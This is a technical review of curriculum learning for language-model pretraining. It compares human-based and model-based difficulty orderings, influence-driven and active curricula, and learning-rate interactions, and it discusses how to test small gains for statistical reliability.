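Only the general text was sorted, and the model got worse on all three general tests. An extra 0.09 bits per byte adds up to 0.54 bits for a six-byte word, which lowers the probability of the right word by almost a third. The developers still describe the decline as small, and they accepted it because they wanted a model that was good at mathematics and tool use.

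It is unclear why sorting general text would help with code and mathematics, which were in random order in both runs. The developers removed documents with extreme complexity scores, usually garbled text, from the curriculum run only. They report no repeated runs, so the gain of 0.03 on mathematics could also be due to chance.

The comparison used about 1% as much text as the training stage it was meant to inform, and at 1.4 tokens per parameter both models had barely begun to learn. The full model then trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens that were not ordered by complexity, followed by further stages for long documents and reasoning. It does well for its size, scoring 75.0% on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, but the developers did not train a model at the same scale on randomly ordered data, so this score cannot show whether the curriculum helped.

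## Ordering by what the model itself finds hard

Curricula based on human measures may have failed because people and language models find different texts hard. Elgaar and Amiri did find that their word-based scores correlated with a model's loss, but the mixture of sources could explain much of the correlation. A more direct test is to order texts by how hard a model finds them. If the mismatch is the problem, this order should beat both random order and human-based orders in the same setting.

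### Difficulty scores from teacher models

Chobey and colleagues scored sentences by surprisal using five small LSTMs, called teachers, each trained on a different fifth of the 10-million-word BabyLM corpus. A sentence's difficulty was its average surprisal under the four teachers that had not trained on it, so no sentence counted as easy just because a teacher had memorised it.

The resulting order was close to sorting by length. The difficulty score had a correlation of 0.89 with sentence length, and length and word frequency together explained 93% of its variation. Chobey and colleagues conclude that length alone would probably have given a comparable curriculum.

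This is odd, because they define the score as the average surprisal per word, which need not rise with length. But the teachers' scores for the same sentence had an average standard deviation of 113 bits, whereas guessing uniformly among the 50,272 tokens in the vocabulary gives a surprisal of only 15.6 bits per token. The software may have summed the surprisals instead of averaging them, which would make the score grow with length. The experiment is therefore closer to another test of sentence length than to one of model-based difficulty.

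The table gives the average accuracy over the 12 BLiMP phenomena, in percent:

| Training | Steps | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 144,685 | 64.5 |
| Curriculum | 150,001 | 63.2 |
| Random order | 231,496 | 65.6 |
| Curriculum, then three epochs in random order | 231,496 | 67.8 |

The curriculum alone did worse than random order on most tests. With the extra epochs, the curriculum model beat the random baseline on 11 of the 12 phenomena and trailed it by 14 points on the other, matching words like "herself" to the right noun. It had no clear advantage on tasks that need factual knowledge or inference. Chobey and colleagues trained each model only once and warn that the improvements could be noise.

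They also tested whether a curriculum makes a model's surprisals more like human reading behaviour, using a collection of reading times for seven types of difficult sentence. In one type, such as "The little girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", readers slow down at "remained" because they have taken "fed" as the main verb. Readers slow down less at the same word in "The little girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm". This test converts a model's surprisals into predicted reading times and compares the predicted slowdown with the real one.

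The curriculum made no visible difference. For five of the seven types, every model's prediction was off by more than 25 milliseconds, and the models greatly underestimated how hard the sentences are for people. GPT-2, which had trained on far more text, and an LSTM trained on Wikipedia were about equally wrong.

### Estimating influence from gradients

*Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* uses a measure further from human ideas of difficulty. Loris Schoenegger and colleagues scored each text by how much training on it helps a model predict the rest of the corpus.

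The method relies on the gradient. A small training step on text z moves the parameters against the gradient g(z). To a first approximation, this changes the loss on another text z′ by

−η g(z) · g(z′),

where η is the learning rate. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and training on z lowers the loss on z′. The influence of z is the average of this product over all texts in the corpus, leaving out the learning rate:

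influence(z) = g(z) · mean of g(z′).

In early trials the score was biased against long texts, so the researchers scaled all the gradients to the same size to reduce the effect of text length, and only direction counted. Suppose a corpus has three texts and a model has two parameters, with scaled gradients (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The mean is (0.4, 0.47), and the influences are 0.40, 0.60 and 0.13. The second text scores highest because its gradient lies between the other two. In general, the more typical a text is, the higher its influence.

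Influence changes during training, so Schoenegger and colleagues trained a model on the texts in random order for ten epochs and saved it after each one. They computed the influence of every text on all ten saved versions, using only the gradients for the input embeddings (the numbers that represent each token at the model's input). They then trained a new model from scratch on the reordered text.

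They built ten curricula from these scores. Six sorted the whole corpus in every epoch by the influence measured at that point, either from high to low or low to high. Some of these also shuffled the texts within groups of 1,000, or gave extra weight to texts that stayed influential for several epochs. A seventh dropped the less influential half in each epoch and shuffled the rest. Two divided the corpus into ten levels by total influence and spent one epoch on each, without returning to earlier levels. The last alternated between high- and low-influence levels.

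### Influence against human-based orders

The comparison included three orders based on ideas about what people find difficult. One presented the sources in five stages, starting with speech to children. Another sorted texts by lexical diversity, measured as the type-token ratio in a moving window of five words. The third sorted texts by how common their words were.

Schoenegger and co-workers trained an encoder with 126 million parameters (RoBERTa type) and a decoder with 97 million (Llama type), each on three corpora of 10 million words. They used the official BabyLM corpus, a version with equal numbers of words from each stage, and a version that also cut the text into pieces of exactly 100 words. With 14 orders, including random, this made 84 models, one for each combination. The table shows the random baseline's average accuracy over a range of language tasks, in percent, and how many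 points each order gained or lost:

| Model and corpus | Random | Influence, best of 10 | Influence, average of 10 | Source | Lexical diversity | Word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, official | 46.6 | +12.4 | +9.4 | +11.8 | +11.0 | +9.5 |
| Encoder, balanced | 51.2 | +8.0 | +4.4 | +3.9 | +3.8 | −0.3 |
| Encoder, 100-word pieces | 49.2 | +4.5 | +3.2 | +4.1 | +2.6 | +3.9 |
| Decoder, official | 54.1 | +4.3 | +0.2 | +1.1 | +3.1 | +0.7 |
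| Decoder, balanced | 53.6 | +4.6 | +1.6 | −1.4 | +1.9 | +4.0 |
| Decoder, 100-word pieces | 52.3 | +3.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The paper concludes that a curriculum helps if it defines difficulty in terms of the model. The best influence curriculum has the highest score in every row, but it was picked from ten, while each human-based order was tried only once. On the official corpus, only one of the ten influence curricula gave the encoder a higher score than ordering by source, and all three human-based orders scored above the influence average. Charpentier and colleagues cite this paper as evidence for selection by the model and describe a large advantage, which these figures don't show.

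The large gains for the encoder also depend on a very weak baseline. On the official corpus, the randomly ordered encoder scored 46.2% on BLiMP, which is below chance. Other encoders trained on about 10 million words in random order have scored far higher, including one in CLIMB that reached 75.5%. The best influence curriculum reached 70.0%, so its gain mostly made up for the failure of the baseline run.

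The encoder's 42 BLiMP scores fall into two groups, from 46% to 58% and from 61% to 70%, as if some runs started learning and others stalled. A small number of updates may partly explain this. Split into 100-word pieces, the corpus has about 100,000 texts, so batches of 2,048 give only about 49 updates per epoch, and every encoder trained on this version scored in the lower group. On the other two corpora, 23 of the 26 ordered runs reached the upper group and neither random run did. Almost any ordering may therefore help an encoder start learning when it gets few updates, but two random runs are too few to be sure.

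The decoder's gains are smaller, and its baselines have problems too. On the official and balanced corpora, the decoder trained on randomly ordered data had a higher loss on held-out text at the end of training than at the beginning.

### Easy to hard in a human sense

The best orders did not consistently run from easy to hard. Schoenegger and co-workers found that orders starting with high-influence texts agreed slightly more with orders by lexical diversity and word frequency, so influential texts tend to be a little easier by human measures. But sorting from high to low influence did not reliably beat the reverse. The best decoder on the official corpus was trained on the most influential texts first, while the best one on the balanced corpus was trained on the least influential first.

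The encoder gained 12.4 points from the curriculum that dropped half the texts and shuffled the rest, so this result is about data selection. The decoder gained only 0.2 points from its version of this curriculum, in which more than 90% of the examples were speech to children.

Schoenegger and co-workers suggest that the sorted curricula may help because sorting in either direction puts similar texts in the same batch. That would explain why sorting by lexical diversity also did well. Dini and colleagues saw related effects in their Italian models, where forward and reversed orders improved the same features.

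The schedule also mattered. The two curricula that spent one epoch on each level and never returned to earlier levels lowered the decoder's score by 3 to 5 points on all three corpora. Taking the difficulty measure from the model did not make up for the loss of variety caused by training on one level at a time.

A text's influence also depends on how the corpus is divided into texts. Speech to children makes up 28% of the words in the official corpus but 54% of the texts, since its texts are short. The score averages over texts, so similarity to speech to children counts for more than similarity to books. In the curriculum that went through the levels from high to low influence, speech to children came mostly in early epochs, but it moved towards the end when all the texts had 100 words.

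### Active curriculum language modelling

An influence curriculum is complete before the final model starts training, whereas active curriculum language modelling uses the model's own surprisals to choose what it trains on next. Hong, Loáiciga and Sayeed introduced the method for the first BabyLM contest in *A surprisal oracle for active curriculum language modeling* (2023) and updated it in *A surprisal oracle for when every layer counts* (2024). The idea comes from active learning, where people label the examples for which a classifier's predictions are least certain. Text needs no labels, so the method only chooses the next training examples.

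Fysikoudi, Loáiciga and Sayeed (2025), in *Active Curriculum Language Modeling over a Hybrid Pre-training Method*, applied it to GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner. Training goes through these steps:

1. The model trains on a random sample of sequences, each 128 tokens long in most runs.
2. The software turns every sequence in the corpus into a list of surprisals, one per token. A simple model based on three-token sequences supplies the first set.
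3. Among the sequences already used for training, the software finds the one that now has the highest surprisal.
4. It searches the unused sequences for those with the most similar lists of surprisals, and the model trains on these.
5. The software recalculates the surprisals with the updated model and returns to step 3.

The match depends on where the difficult tokens are. Take a four-token sequence with surprisals (2, 9, 1, 7). Its straight-line distance is 1.7 from (3, 8, 1, 6) but 13.0 from (9, 2, 7, 1), even though the latter has the same average surprisal as the original sequence. This kind of similarity may not be useful, because if the software had cut the text one token later, every surprisal would move to a different position and the same passage could have quite different neighbours.

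The procedure has no fixed direction from easy to hard. It keeps looking for text that resembles what currently confuses the model most.

Fysikoudi and colleagues report that their models beat their own GPT-BERT baseline in every category except BLiMP and past-tense forms. This baseline used sequences of 128 tokens throughout, whereas the official one moved to longer sequences. Some of their curriculum models also had smaller vocabularies or batches than the baseline, so only the first two rows of this table are a matched comparison. The other rows compare the method with a control that looked for text resembling the least surprising sequence. All scores are percentages:

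| Vocabulary and batch size | Selection | BLiMP | GLUE tasks | Entity tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens, batch 256 | None | 54.2 | 62.1 | 16.0 |
| 8,192 tokens, batch 256 | Like the most surprising | 52.8 | 61.5 | 16.5 |
| 4,000 tokens, batch 64 | Like the most surprising | 56.5 | 62.5 | 25.5 |
| 4,000 tokens, batch 64 | Like the least surprising | 54.3 | 61.2 | 40.9 |
| 6,000 tokens, batch 256 | Like the most surprising | 54.6 | 61.5 | 36.0 |
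| 6,000 tokens, batch 256 | Like the least surprising | 55.3 | 61.2 | 35.3 |

With the same settings, the curriculum was slightly worse than ordinary training on BLiMP and GLUE. Looking for confusing text had no consistent advantage over looking for easy text. The 15-point gap in entity tracking is hard to interpret because scores on this test are unstable. In one run, accuracy reached 41.8% after 20 million tokens but ended at 13.4%.

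In the official results, Charpentier and colleagues give separate averages for language tasks and for resemblance to people, which covers reading times, word learning and the endings that people give to made-up words:

| Model trained on 10 million words | Language tasks | Resemblance to people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT with active curriculum | 50.3 | 21.5 |
| GPT-BERT baselines (six versions) | 54.0–57.3 | 9.5–18.9 |
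| GPT-2 baseline | 49.1 | 19.8 |

The entry scored lower than every GPT-BERT baseline on language tasks, but higher than all the baselines on resemblance to people. The curriculum may not be responsible for the greater resemblance. Fysikoudi and colleagues highlight scores of 61 to 79 on forming nouns from made-up adjectives, but their GPT-BERT models without a curriculum scored 71 to 74 on the same test.

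The researchers' ordinary GPT-BERT also did poorly on BLiMP, so the curriculum is not the main reason for the low language scores. They had adapted the code to different hardware and think this may have affected the results. Their published settings also list only 149 training steps, compared with 9,914 for the official baseline, although the smaller number may refer to a single round of selection.

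### Choosing which words to hide

Edman and Fraser (2025), in *Mask and You Shall Receive*, won the award for language tasks in the 10-million-word track with a method that leaves the order of the texts unchanged. They trained an encoder, masking tokens more often if it predicted them poorly. After every 200 batches, the software updates each vocabulary token's masking rate, with 20% of the weight on the old rate and 80% on p × (1 − accuracy), where p is the overall rate. If p is 15% and the model now predicts a token correctly 90% of the time, the token's rate falls from 15% to 4.2%, before the software rescales all the rates to keep their average at p. The method masks common words most often early in training, then shifts towards less common ones, so a kind of vocabulary curriculum emerges without being designed. The gains over ordinary masking were small. Over three runs with a falling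 overall rate, BLiMP rose from 70.8% to 71.3% and the average on fine-tuning tasks from 69.4% to 70.1%. The winning model's official score was 58.3, one point above the best GPT-BERT baseline, but the model also had a different architecture and trained on synthetic paraphrases instead of speech to children.

### The cost of model-based difficulty

An influence curriculum needs a trained model before training can begin. Schoenegger and co-workers report that training one model took about 2 hours 20 minutes on four GPUs, or 9 GPU-hours. Computing influence on the official corpus took 109 GPU-hours, apparently for both architectures together, or about 55 GPU-hours each. Training the first model, scoring the texts and training the final model therefore takes nearly eight times as many GPU-hours as one ordinary run.

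The final model stays within the BabyLM limit on exposure, but the first model has already trained on as much text. Computing gradients for ten saved versions takes another ten passes through the corpus. The reported gains come from comparing only the final model with a random baseline that also trained for ten epochs. To show that the whole procedure is more efficient, an experimenter would have to give the baseline the same extra computation, for instance to tune its batch size and learning rate.

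The computation needed for scoring would matter less if one set of scores could serve many training runs, or if a small model's scores worked for a much larger one. Schoenegger and co-workers did not test either possibility. They suggest reducing the computation by reusing gradients from the first model's training instead of recomputing them one text at a time.

Chobey and colleagues used small teachers, but each needed 54 to 67 passes through its fifth of the corpus. Active curriculum language modelling doesn't need a fully trained model in advance, but it has to score the remaining text again after every round. Adaptive masking adds very little computation because its accuracy figures come from predictions the model already makes during training.

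## What the experiments have in common and where they differ

The table below lists the main experiments. They used different tests, so effect sizes are not comparable across rows. A dash means there is no clear early comparison.

| Experiment | Source of the measure | Training data | Model | Passes | Baseline and runs | Early effect | Final effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elman, 1993 | Relative clauses | Artificial, 10,000 sentences per phase | Recurrent | 5 per phase | Full mixture, several runs | – | Learned the grammar; baseline failed |
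| Rohde and Plaut, 1997 | Relative clauses | Six artificial languages | Recurrent | 26 | Full mixture, 20 runs per language | – | Worse |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2009 | Word frequency | 631 million five-word windows | Five-word predictor | Several | Full vocabulary, apparently one run | Worse | Slightly better |
| Agrawal and colleagues, 2021 | Readability | 103 million tokens | Encoder | 1 or 2 | Shuffled, one run | +1.2 points after one pass | −2.0 points after two |
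| Edman and Bylinina, 2023 | Six text features | 10 million words | Encoder | Several | Random growing pool, one score | Lower loss at some stages | +0.6 on BLiMP |
| Diehl Martinez and colleagues, 2023 | Vocabulary, source, word class | 10 million words | Encoder | 400,000 steps | Shuffled, one score | – | −3.6 to +0.4 on BLiMP |
| Salhan and colleagues, 2024 | Acquisition theories | Small corpora in five languages | Encoder | 400,000 steps | No curriculum, one score | – | Up to +26 in Japanese, mixed elsewhere |
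| Feng and colleagues, 2024 | Child's age | 29 million words | Decoder | 10 per block | Random, 3 runs | Loss rose in waves | −1.3 on Zorro, within the spread |
| Güven and colleagues, 2025 | Order of acquisition | 77 million tokens | Decoder | 1 | Shuffled, 4 runs | – | −1.2 to −0.1 on BLiMP |
| Toborek and colleagues, 2025 | Simplified articles | 7.2 million tokens | Encoder | Until loss stopped falling | Shuffled, 15 runs | – | Perplexity 65.3 against 69.6 |
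| *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning*, 2025 (human-based orders) | Source, lexical diversity, word frequency | 10 million words | Both | 10 | Random, one run | – | Encoder −0.3 to +11.8, decoder −1.4 to +4.0 |
| Dini and colleagues, 2026 | Readability, length | 240 million tokens | Both | 3 | Ten random orders, 3 runs each | Lower training loss for 15% of the run | Mostly within the range of random orders |
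| *Beyond Random Sampling*, 2026 | Readability, lexical diversity, length | 10 billion tokens | Decoder | 1 | Shuffled, 1 to 3 runs | Mostly ahead until 4 billion tokens | Level or slightly ahead; up to +3.5% after a warm-up |
| Elgaar and Amiri, 2026 | Word norms, verb variation | 300 billion tokens | Decoder | 1 | Shuffled, one score | Similar up to 60 billion tokens | +0.1 to +2.7 up to 160 million parameters, none above |

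Three of these experiments have at least 15 baseline runs, and their results differ. Rohde and Plaut found that starting simple does harm, Toborek and colleagues found that it helps, and Dini and colleagues found hardly any difference. Chance is therefore not the only reason for the conflicting results.

The largest gains all come from comparisons with a weak baseline. Elman's network failed on the full mixture, and the Japanese baseline of Salhan and colleagues scored only 61%. In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning*, the encoder trained on randomly ordered data scored below chance on BLiMP. These curricula may not help a model that already trains well without one.

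### Early gains that fade

Some early leads in training loss only reflect easier text. But *Beyond Random Sampling* measured accuracy on separate benchmarks, so its early lead is probably a real gain in speed. *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* proves for linear regression that the speed-up from an ideal curriculum shrinks as training proceeds, which suggests why such a lead might not last.

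Elgaar and Amiri found the opposite pattern. The different orders gave similar results after 10 to 60 billion tokens, but the small models trained in random order got worse later. An experiment that stopped at 60 billion tokens would not have shown the difference.

### Direction and model type

Reversing the order made little difference to the final results in Dini and colleagues' experiments or in Edman and Bylinina's. It mattered more when Opper and colleagues reversed the order of whole sources and when Elgaar and Amiri reversed an order based on verb variation, but both reversals also changed when the model saw each source. No experiment in the table shows that direction has a reliable effect when the mixture of sources stays constant.

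Elgaar and Amiri's reversed run also suggests that some of the benefit comes from sorting the data, regardless of direction. Their indicator of damage to the output head rose earlier and higher in the reversed run than in the forward run, but it still ended well below its level under random ordering.

Training order can help or hurt encoders more than decoders. Feng and colleagues' encoder barely learned under a phased schedule, while the encoders in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning* gained up to 12 points from a non-random order. This is probably because encoders get a sparser training signal, so on a small corpus a modest change can determine whether they start learning at all.

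### Full sort or mixing

A full sort leaves easy text behind. This does no harm if training on hard text keeps improving the model on easy text too. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, measured this kind of transfer while fine-tuning a model with 1.5 billion parameters. If gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients for two difficulty levels, the relative transfer from level j to level i is

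Re(i, j) = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (gᵢ · gᵢ).

A value of 1 means that a training step on level j helps level i as much as a step on level i itself. A negative value means that it does harm. Ding and Ye compared a strict easy-to-hard order with a version in which random examples replaced half of each stage, and with fully random order (accuracy in percent):

| Task | Easy to hard | Half mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
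| Sudoku | 20.5 | 19.0 | 16.4 |
| School mathematics | 35.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 |
| Programming | 58.0 | 58.2 | 60.7 |

Training on the hardest Sudoku puzzles strongly helped with the easier ones, so the model didn't need to keep training on those. Transfer was much weaker in the other two tasks, where the strict order did worst. This fits the pretraining results of Güven and colleagues, whose curricula did better on some tests when they mixed simple and complex sentences for part of the run. But Ding and Ye's model had already learned language before these experiments, and weak transfer alone doesn't explain why random order beat the half-mixed version in programming.

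The best amount of mixing may also depend on model size, as the BabyLM organisers noted for simplified text. *Beyond Repetition* (Roque and Velasco, 2025) found that interleaving simplified and ordinary text was better at 256 million parameters but not at 124 million.

### When an easy start should speed up learning

Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, worked out a condition under which easy examples help. They replace the loss L with a utility U = exp(−L), which for a single predicted word is the probability that the model gives to the right word. Training should find the parameters θ with the highest average utility. If a curriculum draws each example with probability p, the average becomes

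U_p(θ) = U(θ) + Cov(U_θ, p),

where the covariance, here a sum over the examples, is high if the model does well on the examples that the curriculum favours. Suppose the parameters that are best for the whole corpus also have the highest covariance. They then remain the best under the curriculum, and their lead over every other setting is at least as large as before. Hacohen and Weinshall describe the result as a steeper landscape with the same optimum.

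An invented example with one easy and one hard text shows how this can work and how it can fail:

| Parameters | Utility on easy text | Utility on hard text | Average of both | Easy text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Rival A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rival B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Training on the easy text doubles the true optimum's lead over rival A, from 0.2 to 0.4, but makes rival B look better than the optimum. Rival B is like a network that has learned from simple sentences to match each verb with the nearest noun. The theorem is therefore consistent with both Elman's result and Rohde and Plaut's.

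The theorem only partly applies to language models. It defines an easy example as one with low loss under the best possible model, and human measures are only a rough substitute for that loss. It also assumes that harder examples never have a higher probability than easier ones, which rules out a full sort.

Hacohen and Weinshall tested the idea on images. A network learning to distinguish five kinds of small mammal improved faster with a curriculum and reached higher accuracy, averaged over 50 runs. Starting with a fixed share of the easiest images and then switching to the whole set worked about as well as a gradual schedule, so most of the benefit came at the start of training.

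Order provably matters for some artificial problems. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) considers parity, the task of deciding whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. With a noisy version of gradient descent, a network learns the task in fewer steps if it trains on sparse inputs first than if it trains without a curriculum. Elman's "exclusive or" task is parity with two bits, but starting with only some of the examples made his network learn the wrong rule. Even for closely related tasks, the choice of easy examples can therefore determine whether a curriculum helps.

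### Short training and noisy data

In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. They tried 180 growing-pool schedules on each of two standard photo datasets, with three orders (easy first, hard first and random) and three seeds.

Wu and colleagues found that many curricula beat the average of ordinary training. Picking the best of 180 schedules gives curricula an advantage, so they also trained 540 ordinary models, divided them into 180 groups of three and used the best group's average as a baseline. No curriculum was significantly better than this baseline. Pools of training data that grew in random order did as well as sorted ones.

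Curricula had no advantage with 17,600 training steps (about 50 epochs). With 1,760 or 352 steps, starting with easy images helped, but starting with hard ones did not. With 352 steps (one epoch), even a randomly ordered pool beat ordinary training.

Large language models usually train for about one pass over their data, so they resemble the short runs more than the long ones. The gains in *Beyond Random Sampling* fit this comparison. However, Güven and colleagues also trained for one epoch and found no benefit, and the curriculum made general knowledge slightly worse in the early test of *ZGCM-1*.

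Curricula also helped when Wu and colleagues gave 20% to 80% of the images wrong labels. The best schedules for 20% and 60% noise left out the mislabelled images. The equivalent for text would be closer to cleaning the corpus than to ordering it. Human measures are also poor at finding noise, as Edman and Bylinina's ranking showed.

Wu and colleagues found that similar networks learn images in a similar order even when the data is shuffled. This supports Rohde and Plaut's argument that networks start with simple patterns on their own and so gain less from a curriculum.

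### The falling learning rate

In an easy-to-hard sort, a falling learning rate gives the hardest examples the smallest updates. Suppose the rate falls in a straight line to zero and the model sees the corpus in the same order on every pass. The table shows how much of the summed learning rate goes to each end of the ranking, where shuffled training would give each tenth about 10%:

| Passes | Easiest tenth | Hardest tenth |
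|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 13% | 7% |
| 10 | 11% | 9% |

The problem is therefore much worse in a single pass than in the ten passes of a typical BabyLM run. A phased schedule behaves like a single pass even if it repeats each block several times, because the model never returns to earlier blocks.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 30 billion tokens of web text. They sorted the text from low to high by an automatic quality score rather than by difficulty for people. With a constant learning rate, training in this order gave a clearly lower loss on held-out text than training in random order. The advantage shrank when the learning rate decayed further or for longer, and eventually almost disappeared.

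Their simplest remedy is to lower the rate less, to about a third of its peak. Another is to keep it constant and average the parameters of the last six saved versions of the model. Averaging cancels some of the noise in the updates, which is the main purpose of lowering the rate, without making the updates smaller. The table gives the average score on eight benchmarks:

| Learning rate | Random order | Low to high quality |
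|---|---|---|
| Falls throughout (cosine) | 49.1 | 49.7 |
| Constant, then falls | 50.6 | 50.3 |
| Constant, with averaging | 49.9 | 51.0 |

The sorted order gained most in the last row, but its score is only 0.4 points above the best score for random order, and each setting has one score. The benchmark scores also fit the explanation less well than the loss does, because the sorted order was slightly ahead even with the cosine schedule. The loss test favours the sorted order because the held-out text was of high quality, like the text at the end of training. Luo and colleagues raised the gain over standard training to 1.64 points by combining averaging with a milder fall in the learning rate.

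*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) confirmed the interaction in more than 250 runs. One model with 630 million parameters first trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on another 21 billion that included a fixed amount of mathematics. Spreading the mathematics out gave the lowest loss on mathematical text when the learning rate fell throughout this second stage, but saving it all for the end was best when the rate stayed constant. In all 19 comparisons of when to start lowering the rate, the best time was well after the mathematics first appeared.

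Other developers have reported similar effects. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), adding more curated text in the last 10% of training helped when the learning rate had stayed constant until then, but not when it had been falling all along. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) finds that under some schedules the best place for valuable text may be well before the end of training. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model whose developers adopted the averaging method.

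*Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that lowering the learning rate all the way to zero works best for ordinary pretraining. A model trained this way on 80 tokens per parameter reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with a rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak. A curriculum with a constant rate gives up this benefit, so it must beat shuffled training with a falling rate, not just shuffled training with the same constant rate.

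A falling learning rate may explain some of the failures of human-based curricula. Güven and colleagues, Oba and colleagues, and El-Naggar and colleagues all lowered the rate as the text got harder, while *Beyond Random Sampling* kept it fixed and reported gains. A falling rate can't explain every failure, because Rohde and Plaut kept the rate constant until the last pass and starting simple still did worse. Small updates at the end of training could help if the text ranked hardest is actually leftover fragments of tables. No experiment in the table tested a human-based order under both a constant and a falling rate.

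### Reading a gain of half a point

Suppose a curriculum model scores 75.5% on BLiMP and a random baseline scores 75.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across seeds. This spread is fairly small, since Opper and colleagues saw standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.9.

With one run each, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √2, or 0.57 points. Even if order had no effect, a gap of at least 0.5 points in either direction would occur 38% of the time, so the result is almost no evidence about the curriculum's effect.

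With five runs each, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.4 × √(2/5), or 0.25 points, so the same gain of 0.5 is now about two standard deviations. If the experimenter estimates the spread from these ten runs, the 95% confidence interval goes from −0.1 to 1.1 points and the p-value is about 0.08. This is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out chance. An experimenter would need about eleven runs of each order for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.5 points at the usual 5% level.

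Testing several curricula makes the problem worse. If ten curricula have no effect and each gets one run, the best of them will still beat the baseline by about 0.6 points on average. This is why Wu and colleagues compared their best curriculum with the best of many ordinary runs.

### Controls for a convincing test

A convincing test of a curriculum needs several controls:

- The models should have processed the same number of tokens whenever the experimenter compares them, with the same sequence length and batch size. Salhan, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?*, changed only the sequence length and found that shorter sequences were better for BLiMP and longer ones for forming new words.
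- The baseline should include several random orders and several starting seeds. If the curriculum uses a growing pool, one baseline should use a pool that grows at the same speed in random order.
- A reversed curriculum should use the same schedule. If both directions help equally, the benefit comes from grouping similar texts and not from starting with easy ones.
- The proportions of the sources should stay constant throughout training.
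- Each order needs its own learning rate, chosen with the same amount of tuning. Hacohen and Weinshall point out that a small starting pool acts like a higher learning rate, and they suspect that an arbitrary choice of rate distorted the earlier results in *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*.

*Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026), a study of text that switches between languages, meets some of these conditions. It compares shuffled text with a three-stage order, using eight seeds and a separate learning-rate schedule for each.

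No experiment in the table has all the controls. Dini and colleagues come closest, with a single source, reversed versions of every order and ten random orders, but they varied only the order of the data and did not adapt the learning rate to it.

A full set of controls is practical for small models. An experimenter could test an easy-first, a hard-first and a random order at five learning rates each, then train eleven models per order at the best rate. These 48 runs would take about 430 GPU-hours if each took 9, as one model did in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning*. That is less than the 530 GPU-hours that Elgaar and Amiri report for training their 70-million-parameter model.
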